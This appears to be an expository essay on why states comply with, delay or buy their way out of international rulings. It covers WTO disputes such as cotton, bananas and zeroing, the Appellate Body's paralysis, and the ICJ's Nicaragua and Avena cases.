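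Manufacturing disputes over tariffs or quotas ended in compliance fastest. At any given time, farm disputes over tariffs or quotas were 86% less likely than these to end in compliance, and manufacturing disputes over more complicated measures, such as subsidies or technical standards, were 90% less likely. Farm disputes over complicated measures were about as slow as those two groups, although Spilker had expected them to be the slowest. Compliance was also less likely in disputes between the United States and the EU, and in disputes where the winner depended heavily on the loser's market and would have had trouble retaliating.

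Hofmann and Kim's *The Political Economy of Compliance in WTO Disputes*, which studied almost 100 reports that the DSB adopted between 1995 and 2008, similarly found that governments delayed longer when the industries that benefited from the illegal measure had more political weight. Peritz's *Delivering on Promises* argues more generally that states comply less when domestic industries are politically able to obstruct a particular ruling. Peritz tested this argument on the WTO and the EU's Court of Justice, and built a public database, running to 2016, that records what each losing government changed and how.

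These studies all find that industries influence whether rulings are implemented, but they explain less about how. In the United States, much depends on whether an industry has to stop a government department from acting or only has to keep Congress from voting.

Brewster and Chilton, in *Supplying Compliance*, studied the 37 disputes filed before 2012 that the United States had lost and not settled. By early 2012, it had fully complied in 24 (65%). Five of the seven losses that required a vote in Congress were still unresolved, compared with eight of the other 30. With controls for the complaining country, the industry's political donations and other factors, needing a vote in Congress raised the probability of non-compliance by up to 63 percentage points. It also slowed compliance.

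Nothing else they tested had a statistically significant effect on whether the United States complied. In particular, it was no more likely to comply when the winner bought a lot of American exports and could therefore retaliate hard. With only 37 cases, though, they could easily have missed a real effect, and Spilker's larger sample does suggest that the winner's economic position matters.

Brewster and Chilton point out that some of the cases that needed Congress to act were minor, including one about a single brand of rum. The president has reasons to care about relations with the winning country, whereas members of Congress rarely lose votes by ignoring a WTO ruling. A bill also has to get through both houses, so a handful of opponents can stop it even when most members don't care either way.

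### Seven long disputes

Taylor, in *Beyond Retaliation*, examined every dispute that had reached the retaliation stage and concluded that the losing parties had manipulated the rules to avoid compliance for long periods, sometimes permanently. The table lists the best-known of these disputes, plus two in which the winners held back from retaliating for years.

| Dispute | Ruling adopted | Limit on retaliation per year | Result |
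| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bananas (EU) | 1997 | $191.4 million (United States), $201.6 million (Ecuador) | Settled in 2009 |
| Hormones (EU) | 1998 | $116.8 million (United States), C$11.3 million (Canada) | Ban still in force |
| Foreign Sales Corporation (US) | 2000 | $4.04 billion (EU) | Repealed in 2004, last exemptions in 2006 |
| Section 211 (US) | 2002 | None set | Law amended in 2024 |
| Byrd Amendment (US) | 2003 | 72% of the latest yearly payments | Repealed in 2006, with payments continuing on earlier imports |
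| Gambling (US) | 2005 | $21 million (Antigua and Barbuda) | No change |
| Zeroing (US) | From 2006 | $3.58 billion (China, set in 2019) | Mostly abandoned in 2012 |

The EU's banana rules favoured former European colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific over Latin American growers, many of whom sold through American companies such as Chiquita. The EU changed the rules after it lost at the WTO, but a compliance panel found the new version illegal too. In April 1999 the United States put 100% duties on European goods such as handbags and bed linen. Two years later it agreed to lift them, and the EU promised to switch to a simple tariff by 2006. Garrett and Smith cite this as a case that left the WTO's agenda years before the EU had complied.

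The new tariff came into force on time, but the former colonies still had a duty-free quota, and the EU lost again in 2008. In December 2009 it agreed to cut the tariff from €176 to €114 a tonne in stages. American retaliation probably led to the 2001 deal. Ecuador also had permission to retaliate but never used it. By 2009 the American retaliation had long ended, and the EU also wanted Latin American support in wider trade talks, so the 2008 defeat was at most part of the reason for the 2009 settlement.

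In the Hormones dispute, retaliation failed to change the law. The EU bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the Appellate Body found in 1998 that the EU had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risks. The EU kept the ban past its May 1999 deadline to comply. The United States then put 100% duties on foods including Roquefort cheese, and French farmers protested by dismantling a half-built McDonald's. Public opinion in Europe was strongly against hormone-treated beef, so giving in to American tariffs would have been politically very damaging.

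In 2003 the EU reissued the ban with new scientific studies and declared that it had complied. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties. The Appellate Body left the question open in 2008, and the United States later dropped the duties in exchange for a quota for hormone-free beef.

The Foreign Sales Corporation case is the strongest evidence that retaliation can work. An American tax break let exporters shelter part of their income in foreign subsidiaries, and the WTO ruled that it was an illegal export subsidy. In November 2000 Congress replaced it with another tax break that had much the same effect, and the WTO ruled against that one too. Arbitrators then allowed the EU to retaliate against $4.04 billion of trade a year, by far the largest amount until then.

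In March 2004 the EU imposed a 5% duty on a list of American goods and raised it by one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax break for exporters that October, when the duty had reached 12%. Some companies could still use the tax break under old contracts, so the EU prepared to bring the duties back, and Congress ended those exemptions in May 2006. The EU's pressure clearly mattered, given the timing. But the 2004 law also gave American companies about $140 billion in other tax cuts, which made the repeal much easier for exporters to accept.

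The Byrd Amendment gave the proceeds of anti-dumping duties to the American companies that had requested them. Eleven WTO members sued, and most won permission to retaliate. The EU and Canada began in May 2005, followed by Mexico and Japan. The sums were modest, about $28 million for the EU in the first year. Congress still voted for repeal within a year, as part of a bill to reduce the budget deficit. Repeal let the Treasury keep the money, which gave lawmakers a reason to support it that was unrelated to the WTO. But companies continued to receive money from duties on goods imported before October 2007, and the EU kept retaliating for more than a decade.

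Zeroing is a way of calculating anti-dumping duties, which a country may impose when foreign companies sell goods there for less than they charge at home. Suppose a Japanese company sells one roll of steel in the United States for $10 less than in Japan, and another for $10 more. On average, it isn't dumping. But with zeroing, American officials would count the second sale as zero instead of minus $10, and find average dumping of $5 a roll.

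The United States lost a series of cases over zeroing from 2006 on. It stopped zeroing in new investigations in 2007 but continued in its yearly reviews of existing duties. It agreed to change those reviews only in February 2012, when requests to retaliate from the EU and Japan were pending. The change didn't need Congress, so legislative gridlock can't explain the delay. Domestic steelmakers liked zeroing, which fits Peritz's argument better. US officials then used zeroing against a narrower category of sales, and the United States lost cases over that to South Korea in 2016 and China in 2017. Both disputes were still under WTO surveillance in December 2025.

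Section 211, a provision in a 1998 US spending law, kept American courts from recognising certain trademarks linked to businesses that Cuba had confiscated, including the Havana Club rum brand. The Appellate Body found in 2002 that the provision treated foreign owners worse than American ones. The EU agreed to repeated extensions and never asked to retaliate, and Congress left the provision unchanged for more than two decades.

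In December 2024 a new law extended the restriction to owners of all nationalities. This appears to have removed the discrimination, and by the end of 2025 the dispute was no longer on the list of American status reports. The law's main supporters were opponents of the Cuban government who wanted stronger protection against Cuban trademark claims, so if the United States has now complied, the WTO ruling was at most a small part of the reason.

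Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, had the least leverage of any winner. It had built an online betting industry that American law shut out of the US market. The Appellate Body accepted that a country may ban online gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States seemed to let only domestic companies take online bets on horse races. The United States could have complied by opening the market to foreign companies or by stopping the domestic ones, but it did neither.

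Antigua claimed $3.4 billion a year, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. They let it retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights, since higher tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antiguans. The DSB gave final permission in January 2013, but Antigua has never used it. At $21 million a year since the 2006 compliance deadline, its losses total more than $400 million. In 2007 the United States announced that it would withdraw its commitment to open the gambling market and offered other countries trade concessions in return.

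The size of the sanction only partly explains this. Congress responded to the billions of dollars in retaliation available to the EU but not to the millions available to Antigua. Yet it repealed the Byrd Amendment when retaliation was fairly small, and the EU kept its hormone ban despite much larger sums. Retaliation seems to work best when compliance is politically easy at home, as when Congress could offer exporters another tax cut or put the money to other uses.

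### How the Appellate Body stopped working

The Appellate Body should have seven members, and three must hear each appeal. The DSB appoints them by consensus, so one government can block an appointment. Froese traces the American blockade to the Obama administration, which opposed a second term for the American member, Jennifer Hillman, in 2011 and for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea in 2016. The first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the body could no longer hear new appeals.

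American officials complained that members of the WTO's appeals court had invented rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to. The rulings on zeroing and other anti-dumping methods were among their main grievances. The United States had negotiated for a stronger dispute system in the 1990s to enforce its rights against others, but turned against the appeals court after losing too many cases. The Biden administration continued to block appointments to the court. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, describes the result as "a kind of limbo" but rejects the view that the whole system is finished.

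Trade lawyers call an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, an "appeal into the void". The appeal stays pending, so the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) can't adopt the panel's report. Without adoption, there is no deadline for compliance and the winner can't ask for permission to retaliate.

In February 2026 the United States appealed a panel ruling on its clean energy tax credits under the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. The WTO's Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal because the United States has blocked appointments to it, and the ruling cannot become binding while the appeal is pending. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) notes that the United States blocked new appointments for the 95th time at the same meeting. The EU also appealed to the non-functioning body in August 2020, after Russia won a ruling on anti-dumping calculations,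 although the EU had offered Russia an alternative appeal procedure.

A government that intends to ignore a ruling can now legally keep it from becoming binding by appealing. Not every loser does this, and the United States let the olives ruling become binding in 2021. But the option makes WTO compliance rates after 2019 hard to compare with Reich's figures. If the most reluctant losers appeal, the rulings that become binding will mostly be ones that governments are willing to accept, and the compliance rate could rise while the system gets weaker.

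### An appeals court for those who want one

In 2020 the EU and a group of other members set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). WTO rules have always let two members send a dispute to arbitration, and the MPIA's members promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among themselves. Three arbitrators from a standing pool decide each appeal. Their award is binding without a vote of the Dispute Settlement Body, and the usual rules on deadlines and retaliation apply.

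China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil have joined the MPIA, but the United States has not. The MPIA therefore works for disputes between the EU and China, which is an achievement, but not for disputes with the United States, which has the worst record of compliance.

The substitute court's first award went to the EU in December 2022, in a case about Colombian anti-dumping duties on frozen fries. In December 2025 Colombia told the DSB that it had removed the illegal elements in November. According to the WTO, the EU thanked Colombia and said the matter was still under surveillance. The award did lead to a change in policy, but slowly, after nearly three years.

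### Steel tariffs and national security

In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. The EU, Canada, Mexico, China and Turkey responded with their own tariffs without waiting for the WTO's permission. Froese argues that they were applying what they had learned from authorised retaliation. The EU, for example, put tariffs on Harley-Davidson motorcycles, which came from the home state of the speaker of the House of Representatives. South Korea negotiated without retaliating first, and in Froese's view got a worse deal than the countries that retaliated.

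China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey also took the tariffs to the WTO. The United States relied on an exception for any action that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and argued that each government judges this for itself. In December 2022, the panels rejected that argument. They held that a panel can check whether a government acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations, as the exception requires, and found that a worldwide surplus of steel was not such an emergency.

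The Biden administration rejected the rulings the same day. It said that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's national security decisions and that it would not remove the tariffs in response. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. The reports therefore never became binding and the United States was never obliged to comply with them, although it would almost certainly have refused. In 2025 the second Trump administration raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries.

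The countries that retaliated have not behaved much better. In 2023, panels found that China's and Turkey's tariffs on American goods were also illegal, and both governments appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked a proposal to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body for the 102nd time. Colombia had introduced the proposal on behalf of 132 members. The United States said it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the body departing from WTO agreements (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). In April the American delegation had said that its fundamental concerns remained unaddressed (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). At that meeting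 the EU complained that the WTO no longer guaranteed "a binding, two-tier, independent and impartial resolution of trade disputes" (European Union, *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting*, 2026).

Governments still bring cases. At the November meeting Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5% on most Brazilian exports. The United States objected, which delays a panel but can't prevent one if Brazil asks again. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal, which would leave Brazil with no authorised way to retaliate. Brazil may still want the ruling to support its position in negotiations.

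Some governments are using panel reports in this way. A panel reported in July on China's complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles. Neither side has appealed or asked the DSB to adopt the report. Both have repeatedly asked for more time to negotiate, most recently until 17 December 2026. The report gives them a neutral view of the law, and each knows that the other can still block it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body if the talks fail.

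WTO members discussed at a meeting in October whether to make panel reports final. This would stop losing members from avoiding rulings by appealing them, without bringing back the Appellate Body. It might suit the United States, which objected mainly to that body. But losing members would again face binding rulings and authorised retaliation, and the United States would have to agree to the change, because changing the dispute rules requires consensus.

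## Can a state pay instead of changing its conduct?

A WTO member that loses a dispute can sometimes pay the winner to drop the case. The United States paid Brazil about $796 million in a dispute over cotton subsidies and kept some of the subsidies. But WTO rules give the loser no clear right to pay instead of complying, and a deal between two governments can leave out most of the people the illegal measure hurts.

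### Compensation is temporary, voluntary and rarely in cash

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) ranks the possible outcomes of a dispute. The first choice is a settlement that both sides accept and that complies with the WTO agreements. If there is no such settlement, the aim is usually to get the losing side to withdraw the illegal measure. Compensation is for cases where immediate withdrawal is impracticable, and retaliation is the last resort. Under Article 22.1, compensation and retaliation are "temporary measures", and neither is "preferred to full implementation" of the ruling.

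Article 22.1 also makes compensation voluntary. The loser must negotiate if the winner asks, but it doesn't have to offer anything the winner will accept.

Compensation also has to be consistent with the WTO agreements. A government that offers lower tariffs on other goods normally has to lower them for every member, so the country that won the case shares the benefit with its competitors. Governments can pay cash to that country alone, but they have very rarely done so.

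Retaliation hurts exporters in the losing country, who usually had nothing to do with the illegal measure. Any extra tariff revenue goes to the winning country's treasury, not to its exporters who lost sales because of the measure.

### Which cotton subsidies were illegal?

Brazil complained about American cotton subsidies in 2002. The United States was the world's largest cotton exporter, and its government supported growers with about $3.5 billion a year, when the crop was worth about $4.3 billion. According to the US Congressional Research Service, a panel found two kinds of illegal subsidy in September 2004.

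WTO rules prohibit some subsidies whatever their effects. The panel found two American subsidies of this kind. One was a set of export credit guarantees. The US government promised to repay the bank if a foreign buyer of American crops defaulted, and the fees it charged did not cover its costs. The other was a programme called Step 2, which paid exporters and American mills to buy American cotton when it cost more than foreign cotton. The United States had until 1 July 2005 to withdraw both.

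The panel also faulted payments that rose when cotton prices fell. Such payments can be legal, but these encouraged so much production that the world price fell, which harmed Brazil. The United States had to end either the payments or the harm by 21 September 2005. The panel did not fault crop insurance, which became important later.

In August 2006 Congress ended Step 2, which had cost nearly $3.9 billion since 1991, and in 2008 it closed two of the three credit guarantee programmes. But it kept the payments linked to prices, and Brazil won again before a compliance panel in 2007 and on appeal in 2008.

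### How the arbitrators set a price

Brazil initially asked to retaliate against more than $4 billion of trade a year. In August 2009 the arbitrators allowed $294.7 million, based on figures for 2006, according to USTR (2009), the American trade office. BBC's *US faces sanctions in cotton row* (2009) gives about the same figure. The total had two parts, which were almost equal on the 2006 figures.

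The arbitrators used a model of the world cotton market to estimate what would have happened without the payments linked to prices. Growers outside the United States would have grown more cotton and sold it at a higher price. The arbitrators put the loss to all these growers at roughly $3 billion a year, multiplied it by Brazil's market share of about 5%, and got a fixed amount of $147.3 million a year.

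The amount for the export credit guarantees varied with how much they were used. The arbitrators added the value of the cheap credit to the value of the extra American exports it made possible. They counted the whole effect inside Brazil but only Brazil's share of the effect in other foreign markets. For 2006 the total was $147.4 million.

The WTO arbitrators refused Brazil's request for a further $350 million in retaliation over the Step 2 cotton subsidy programme, because Congress had already repealed it. The United States therefore faced no retaliation for keeping the programme for 13 months after the deadline.

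Tariffs would have raised costs for Brazilian companies that used American machinery and materials, so Brazil also proposed to suspend American intellectual property rights, for example by letting local companies use patents without the owners' permission. The arbitrators allowed this only for the part of the yearly total above a threshold, which was $409.7 million for 2007, so a total of $294.7 million would not have let Brazil suspend any patent rights.

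But use of the export credit guarantees grew. Using 2008 data, Brazil calculated that it could retaliate against $829.3 million of trade from April 2010, including $268.3 million in intellectual property and services. The amount for the other subsidies was fixed, so all of the increase came from the guarantees.

### What the United States paid

The United States and Brazil made a deal in April 2010, before any retaliation began. The United States would pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil would hold off on retaliating. Congressional Research Service's *The WTO Brazil-U.S. Cotton Case* shows that this is exactly the fixed amount the arbitrators set for the subsidies linked to prices. The payment therefore covered those subsidies in full but not the credit guarantees, which the United States agreed to adjust.

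One adjustment excluded Brazilian banks from the guarantees and ended guarantees for sales to Brazil. This reduced the amount of retaliation Brazil was allowed, because the formula had counted the whole effect inside Brazil. Yet total use of the programme had risen since 2008. A losing government can thus reduce the retaliation it faces by no longer harming the country that sued, even if it continues to harm others.

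In September 2013 the US agriculture department cut the monthly payment, citing automatic budget cuts, and in October it stopped paying. Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack said the government had lost its authority to pay. The trade publication Inside U.S. Trade had already reported that experts thought this was untrue. Brazil again considered retaliation and a new compliance panel, but settled on 1 October 2014 for a final $300 million.

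| Period | Payments | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2010 to August 2013 | 40 monthly payments of $12.275 million | $491.0 million |
| September 2013 | One reduced payment | $4.9 million |
| October 2013 to September 2014 | None | $0 |
| October 2014 | Final payment | $300.0 million |
| Total | | $795.9 million |

The first row is based on the Congressional Research Service's assumption that payments began the month after the deal. At most about half of the final $300 million made up for the instalments Brazil had missed. The rest paid for the end of the case and other promises in USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute (WT/DS267)* (2014). Brazil agreed not to challenge American cotton support again until September 2018, and the United States agreed to guarantee export loans for no more than 18 months and to charge higher fees.

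### Who gained, and what happened to the subsidies?

American cotton growers kept their subsidy programmes for four more years, and other American exporters and patent owners avoided retaliation. Brazilian growers got money for work such as pest control, storage and better grading of cotton. American taxpayers paid for both the subsidies and the compensation to Brazil.

Growers in West Africa got almost nothing. Brazil had told the WTO that West African and Brazilian farmers suffered most, and Oxfam estimated that ending American cotton subsidies would raise the world price by 6% to 14%. But USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton* lists Benin and Chad only as third parties, which can make arguments in a case but cannot retaliate after it. By the arbitrators' figures, the award excluded about 95% of the foreign losses. Both deals with Brazil allowed the fund to support cotton projects in other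 developing countries, including those in sub-Saharan Africa, but neither required it to spend a set amount there.

In 2014 Congress replaced most of cotton's price-linked support with subsidised insurance, the kind of support the panel had not faulted. The National Cotton Council, the industry's lobby, helped design the insurance. The Congressional Research Service cites an assessment that, without the WTO case, Congress would probably not have treated cotton so differently from other crops.

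The reform was incomplete and partly temporary. Growers could still get marketing loans, one of the programmes the panels had condemned, and Brazil had promised not to challenge the loans. In February 2018 Congress made growers eligible again for payments triggered by low prices, through a new programme for "seed cotton" (unginned cotton). Brazil has not brought a new case.

In the 2014 settlement, Brazil gave up its strongest means of pressure before anyone had established that the United States had complied. IATP, an American farm policy institute, called the settlement Brazil's "unconditional surrender to U.S. demands". That is too harsh, since Brazil received a lot of money and Congress had ended several of the illegal programmes.

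### Music, beef and clove cigarettes

The United States had already paid compensation in the dispute over Section 110(5), the exemption that lets many American bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. In 2001 arbitrators valued the EU's loss at about €1.22 million a year. The United States then paid $3.3 million into a fund for European composers and songwriters, to cover three years. The arrangement ended in December 2004, and the United States hasn't paid again. Congress hasn't changed the law. At the arbitrators' rate, the unpaid losses since December 2004 come to about €27 million.

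The EU used market access to ease the dispute over its ban on hormone-treated beef. In 2009 it opened a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef, later raised from 20,000 to 45,000 tonnes a year. Australia, Uruguay and other countries could also use the quota, and they took much of it. The United States threatened to bring back its duties, and in 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years. The quota doesn't help ranchers who use hormones, who are still shut out of the EU market.

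Some later deals are similar. Indonesia won a ruling in 2012 against the United States for banning clove cigarettes but not menthol ones. Two years later it dropped the dispute in exchange for concessions on other subjects, and the United States kept the ban. In 2023 India settled a long dispute over its restrictions on American poultry by cutting tariffs on turkey, duck, blueberries and some other American foods.

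In all of these disputes except Cotton, the winner accepted something other than the policy change it had sued for. The outcome in Cotton was a mix of payment and partial compliance.

### Does a loser have a right to buy its way out?

In 1996 the American trade lawyer Judith Bello wrote that WTO rules are "simply not 'binding' in the traditional sense", because the WTO has no police or prisons and relies on voluntary compliance. John Jackson, a leading trade law scholar, replied that the losing side has a legal duty to change its practice, and that compensation and retaliation are only fallbacks. Jackson (2004) recounts in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports* that Bello later agreed that the obligations are binding even when nobody can enforce them.

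Schwartz and Sykes (2002) use the economics of contracts to make the fuller case for a right to buy out, in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*. Nobody can foresee everything when signing a contract, so keeping a promise may turn out to cost one side more than it benefits the other. Both can then be better off if the first side breaks the promise and pays for the damage, which economists call efficient breach. Schwartz and Sykes apply this idea to trade agreements, but measure gains and losses in political support for the governments that signed them.

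Jackson objects that WTO rules also protect companies, which need to know what market they will face, and countries outside the dispute. *Efficient Breach, Reliance and Contract Remedies at the WTO* likewise points out that private exporters suffer the real injury. The cotton dispute supports this objection. A breach is efficient only if the violator's gain exceeds everyone else's total loss, but the United States faced a price of $147.3 million, based on about a twentieth of foreign growers' estimated $3 billion in losses. That estimate probably overstates the economic harm, since growers could plant other crops and foreign mills got cheaper cotton, but it would have to be far too high for $147.3 million to be the right price.

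The next premise is that asking permission would be impractical. The WTO had 144 members at the time, and if a government needed consent from every affected member to break a rule, each could hold out for a bigger share of the gains. Schwartz and Sykes therefore think it is better to let a government break the rule and bear a fixed cost. In Cotton, the United States instead negotiated a release from Brazil. It avoided holdouts mainly because the other injured countries had no right to be paid.

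They also argue that governments would have agreed on a heavier penalty if they had wanted to make compliance compulsory. Retaliation may not exceed the harm, and the arbitrators in the Bananas dispute refused to let the United States go further to punish the EU. Jackson's simpler explanation is that governments were afraid to give an international tribunal the power to punish them. The argument would also imply that states are free to ignore ICJ judgments, which usually carry no penalty, yet nobody draws that conclusion.

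Jackson has the stronger case on the treaty text, though he admits that the WTO rules contain no plain promise to obey like the one in the UN Charter. Schwartz and Sykes reply that "preferred" is a weak word and that a losing government can keep its measure forever if it tolerates retaliation. They compare the WTO's continuing surveillance to a court keeping a child support case open to adjust the payments. Article 22.8 partly supports them, because retaliation can end when the two sides reach a satisfactory solution, even if the loser hasn't removed the measure.

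Article 26 is harder to reconcile with the view that a losing state may keep its measure and pay. It covers unusual complaints about measures that harm another member without breaking any rule. In those cases "there is no obligation to withdraw the measure", and compensation can be a final settlement. Governments would hardly have needed to write this exception if every losing state already had that choice.

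Governments that pay also don't act as if payment entitles them to keep the disputed measure. During the Cotton dispute, the United States argued that it had changed its programmes enough to comply. The USTR memorandum ended the dispute but stated that it did not prejudge whether the United States had carried out the rulings. The United States still files status reports on Section 110(5), more than twenty years after its payment ran out.

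Schwartz and Sykes's account may fit the older trade system better than the present one. *Breach, Remedies and Dispute Settlement in Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Staiger, 2009) suggests that states under the older system had something closer to a right to pay damages, and that the WTO moved towards requiring them to comply.

In practice, the winning state can accept payment instead of compliance, and what it gets depends on how much retaliation it can threaten. Brazil could threaten hundreds of millions of dollars of trade and got a large payment. Antigua, which could threaten far less in its gambling case, has received neither payment nor a change in conduct. This fits Jackson's warning that letting states pay instead of complying favours rich countries.

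### When is money good enough?

Payment works best when the harm was financial and the money reaches the people who suffered it. Section 110(5) came close, since composers had lost royalties and the payment went to a fund for composers. Had the United States kept paying the right amount, they would have had little reason to care whether the money came from bars or the government. But nobody could force it to keep paying. A ban on an illegal measure also has to be monitored, but a payment in its place needs new funding every year as well, and even a more generous deal like Cotton broke down over funding.

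Payment is also a good remedy for harm that is already over. Russia settled the Arctic Sunrise case five years after releasing the ship, so it was not paying to keep the ship.

*Efficient Breach of International Law* (Posner and Sykes, 2011) extends the idea of efficient breach beyond trade. But under the general law of state responsibility, a state must stop a continuing violation even if it pays for the damage, and it must restore the earlier situation where possible before it can offer money instead. A state can give up a claim that is only its own, but it can't sell a release from duties owed to every state, such as the duty not to commit genocide.

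Payment is least adequate when the harm is irreversible. Cotton growers can recover from a bad year if prices rise, but no payment could have reversed Walter LaGrand's execution. The violator may also be unable to pay for a very large loss, and nobody can set an accurate price in advance for a loss of unknown size. In such cases an order has to prevent the act, as the ICJ's provisional measures are meant to do.

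## What do major powers do when a ruling touches their strategic interests?

Major powers usually reject rulings that touch their security, and no binding ruling has clearly been enough on its own to make one give up something it considered militarily important. They do accept losses over fishing grounds and small islands. They have sometimes bargained with the winner years after rejecting a ruling, and several have withdrawn their consent to jurisdiction so that nobody could bring the same kind of case again.

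### Nicaragua sues the United States

In 1979 a left-wing movement, the Sandinistas, overthrew Nicaragua's dictator. The Reagan administration accused the new government of arming rebels in El Salvador. From 1981 the CIA armed and paid a rebel force, the Contras, to fight the Sandinistas. In early 1984 it also had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours.

Expecting a lawsuit, the United States announced on 6 April 1984 that its declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction would not cover disputes with Central American states for the next two years, starting immediately, although the declaration required six months' notice. State Department officials acknowledged that the United States had never before acted to block a specific dispute, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. Robert Owen, the department's top lawyer under President Carter, said people would take the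 step as a concession that the mining of Nicaragua's harbours was illegal.

Nicaragua sued three days later. In May the Court ordered the United States not to mine or block Nicaragua's ports, which was easy to obey because the mining had apparently stopped. In November the judges held that they had jurisdiction. The hardest question was whether Nicaragua had itself consented to be sued, since it had signed a declaration in 1929 but never finished ratifying the statute of the Court's predecessor. The judges found the declaration valid by 11 votes to five. They also found jurisdiction, by 14 votes to two, under a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries, so the case would have gone ahead in some form even if the United States had won the argument about the declaration.

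On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case Nicaragua had brought against it at the ICJ. According to a draft of its public statement, in the Reagan Library's *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, the conflict was "an inherently political problem" that a court could not resolve. In the draft, the United States also cited the makeup of the court, where 11 of the 16 judges came from countries that did not accept compulsory jurisdiction themselves. Its other reason was that much of its evidence was secret and two judges were from Warsaw Pact countries.

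The point about secret evidence was reasonable, since a government can't easily defend a covert war in public. The point about politics was weaker, because the United States had sued Iran during the Tehran hostage crisis, a dispute that was at least as political. It had also sent soldiers on a failed rescue mission before the Court ruled in that case.

According to the ICJ's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the Court ruled on 27 June 1986 that the United States had used force against Nicaragua, intervened in its affairs and interrupted its trade. It rejected the American argument that the United States was helping to defend El Salvador. The United States had to stop immediately and pay reparation, in an amount to be settled later. Most of the main findings passed by 12 votes to three, with the American, British and Japanese judges dissenting.

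The United States won some points despite its absence. The ICJ's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) records that the judges voted 11 to four to apply a reservation in the American declaration. The reservation kept them from ruling under the UN Charter, so they relied mainly on customary law. They also refused to hold the United States responsible for everything the Contras had done, because it had not controlled their operations closely enough.

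### Two vetoes and a dropped claim

Nicaragua went to the Security Council twice, and the United States vetoed both resolutions calling for compliance, the first on 31 July 1986 and the second, based on Article 94 of the Charter, on 28 October. Both times 11 members voted in favour and Britain, France and Thailand abstained. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, called for compliance in November by 94 votes to three, with 47 abstentions. Israel and El Salvador joined the United States in voting against. The Assembly repeated the call every year until 1989, without any visible effect.

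American support for the Contras grew after the judgment. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million in aid, mostly military, two days before the Court ruled, and President Reagan signed it into law that October. Congress stopped military aid in February 1988, when the House narrowly rejected a new request. By then, opponents of aid could point to the Iran–Contra scandal, which had exposed secret payments to the rebels from arms sales to Iran, and to a peace plan agreed by the Central American presidents. These were much better arguments than the judgment, though it may have helped too.

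Nicaragua still had its claim for damages. It filed its figures in March 1988, and Sojourners, an American Christian magazine, reports an estimate of $17 billion. In February 1990 Violeta Chamorro, whom Washington supported, beat the Sandinistas in the presidential election. Before she took office, the outgoing Sandinista majority passed a law to preserve the claim. Country Studies, a series of American government handbooks, notes that the United States wanted the new government to drop the suit, and that the suit was a central unresolved issue when Chamorro visited Washington.

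The assembly repealed the law in June 1991. On 12 September, Nicaragua told the Court it wished to discontinue the case. *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (1992) quotes Nicaragua's letter, which cited agreements with Washington to develop the country's economy "to the maximum extent possible". Sojourners reports that international aid began to arrive within days.

The claim therefore seems to have given Nicaragua some bargaining power, although nobody can say how much. Chamorro's government would have received American aid anyway, because the United States had wanted it to win. The Sandinistas did not treat the deal as final. Their leader, Daniel Ortega, returned to power in 2007, and in 2023 his government demanded more than $12 billion through the UN, according to Q Costa Rica's *Nicaragua demands a "historic debt" of more than US$12 billion*.

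By the 1990s the United States had stopped arming the Contras and lifted its trade embargo on Nicaragua, as the ICJ's 1986 judgment required. But Congress had ended military aid mostly for other reasons, and the embargo lasted until the side Washington backed had won Nicaragua's 1990 election, so there is little sign that the judgment caused either change.

### Avena: a president who tried to comply

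The United States later lost a case that had nothing to do with its strategic interests, yet it failed to comply with most of the ruling. In the Avena case, Mexico sued in 2003 over its nationals on death row, whom police had not told of their right to contact a Mexican consulate. In March 2004 the Court found violations involving 51 of them. It required the United States to review, by means of its own choosing, whether the violation had harmed each man's defence, but it did not order their release.

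On 28 February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that the United States would comply with the judgment by having state courts give effect to it. José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for the rape and murder of two teenage girls, asked the Texas courts for the review it required. They refused, and in March 2008 the Supreme Court agreed with them, six to three, in *Medellín v. Texas*.

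The Supreme Court accepted that the United States had a duty under international law to obey the ICJ, but held that such a duty does not automatically become law in American courts. It read the UN Charter's phrase "undertakes to comply" as a promise of future action by the government. Only Congress, not the president acting alone, could turn that promise into a rule that bound Texas.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion in Medellín. He had been a White House lawyer in 1985, and the draft statement on the Nicaragua case comes from his files. He argued, among other things, that the United States had kept its veto over Security Council enforcement when it joined the UN, and that the government would lose the option of not complying if ICJ judgments applied automatically in American courts.

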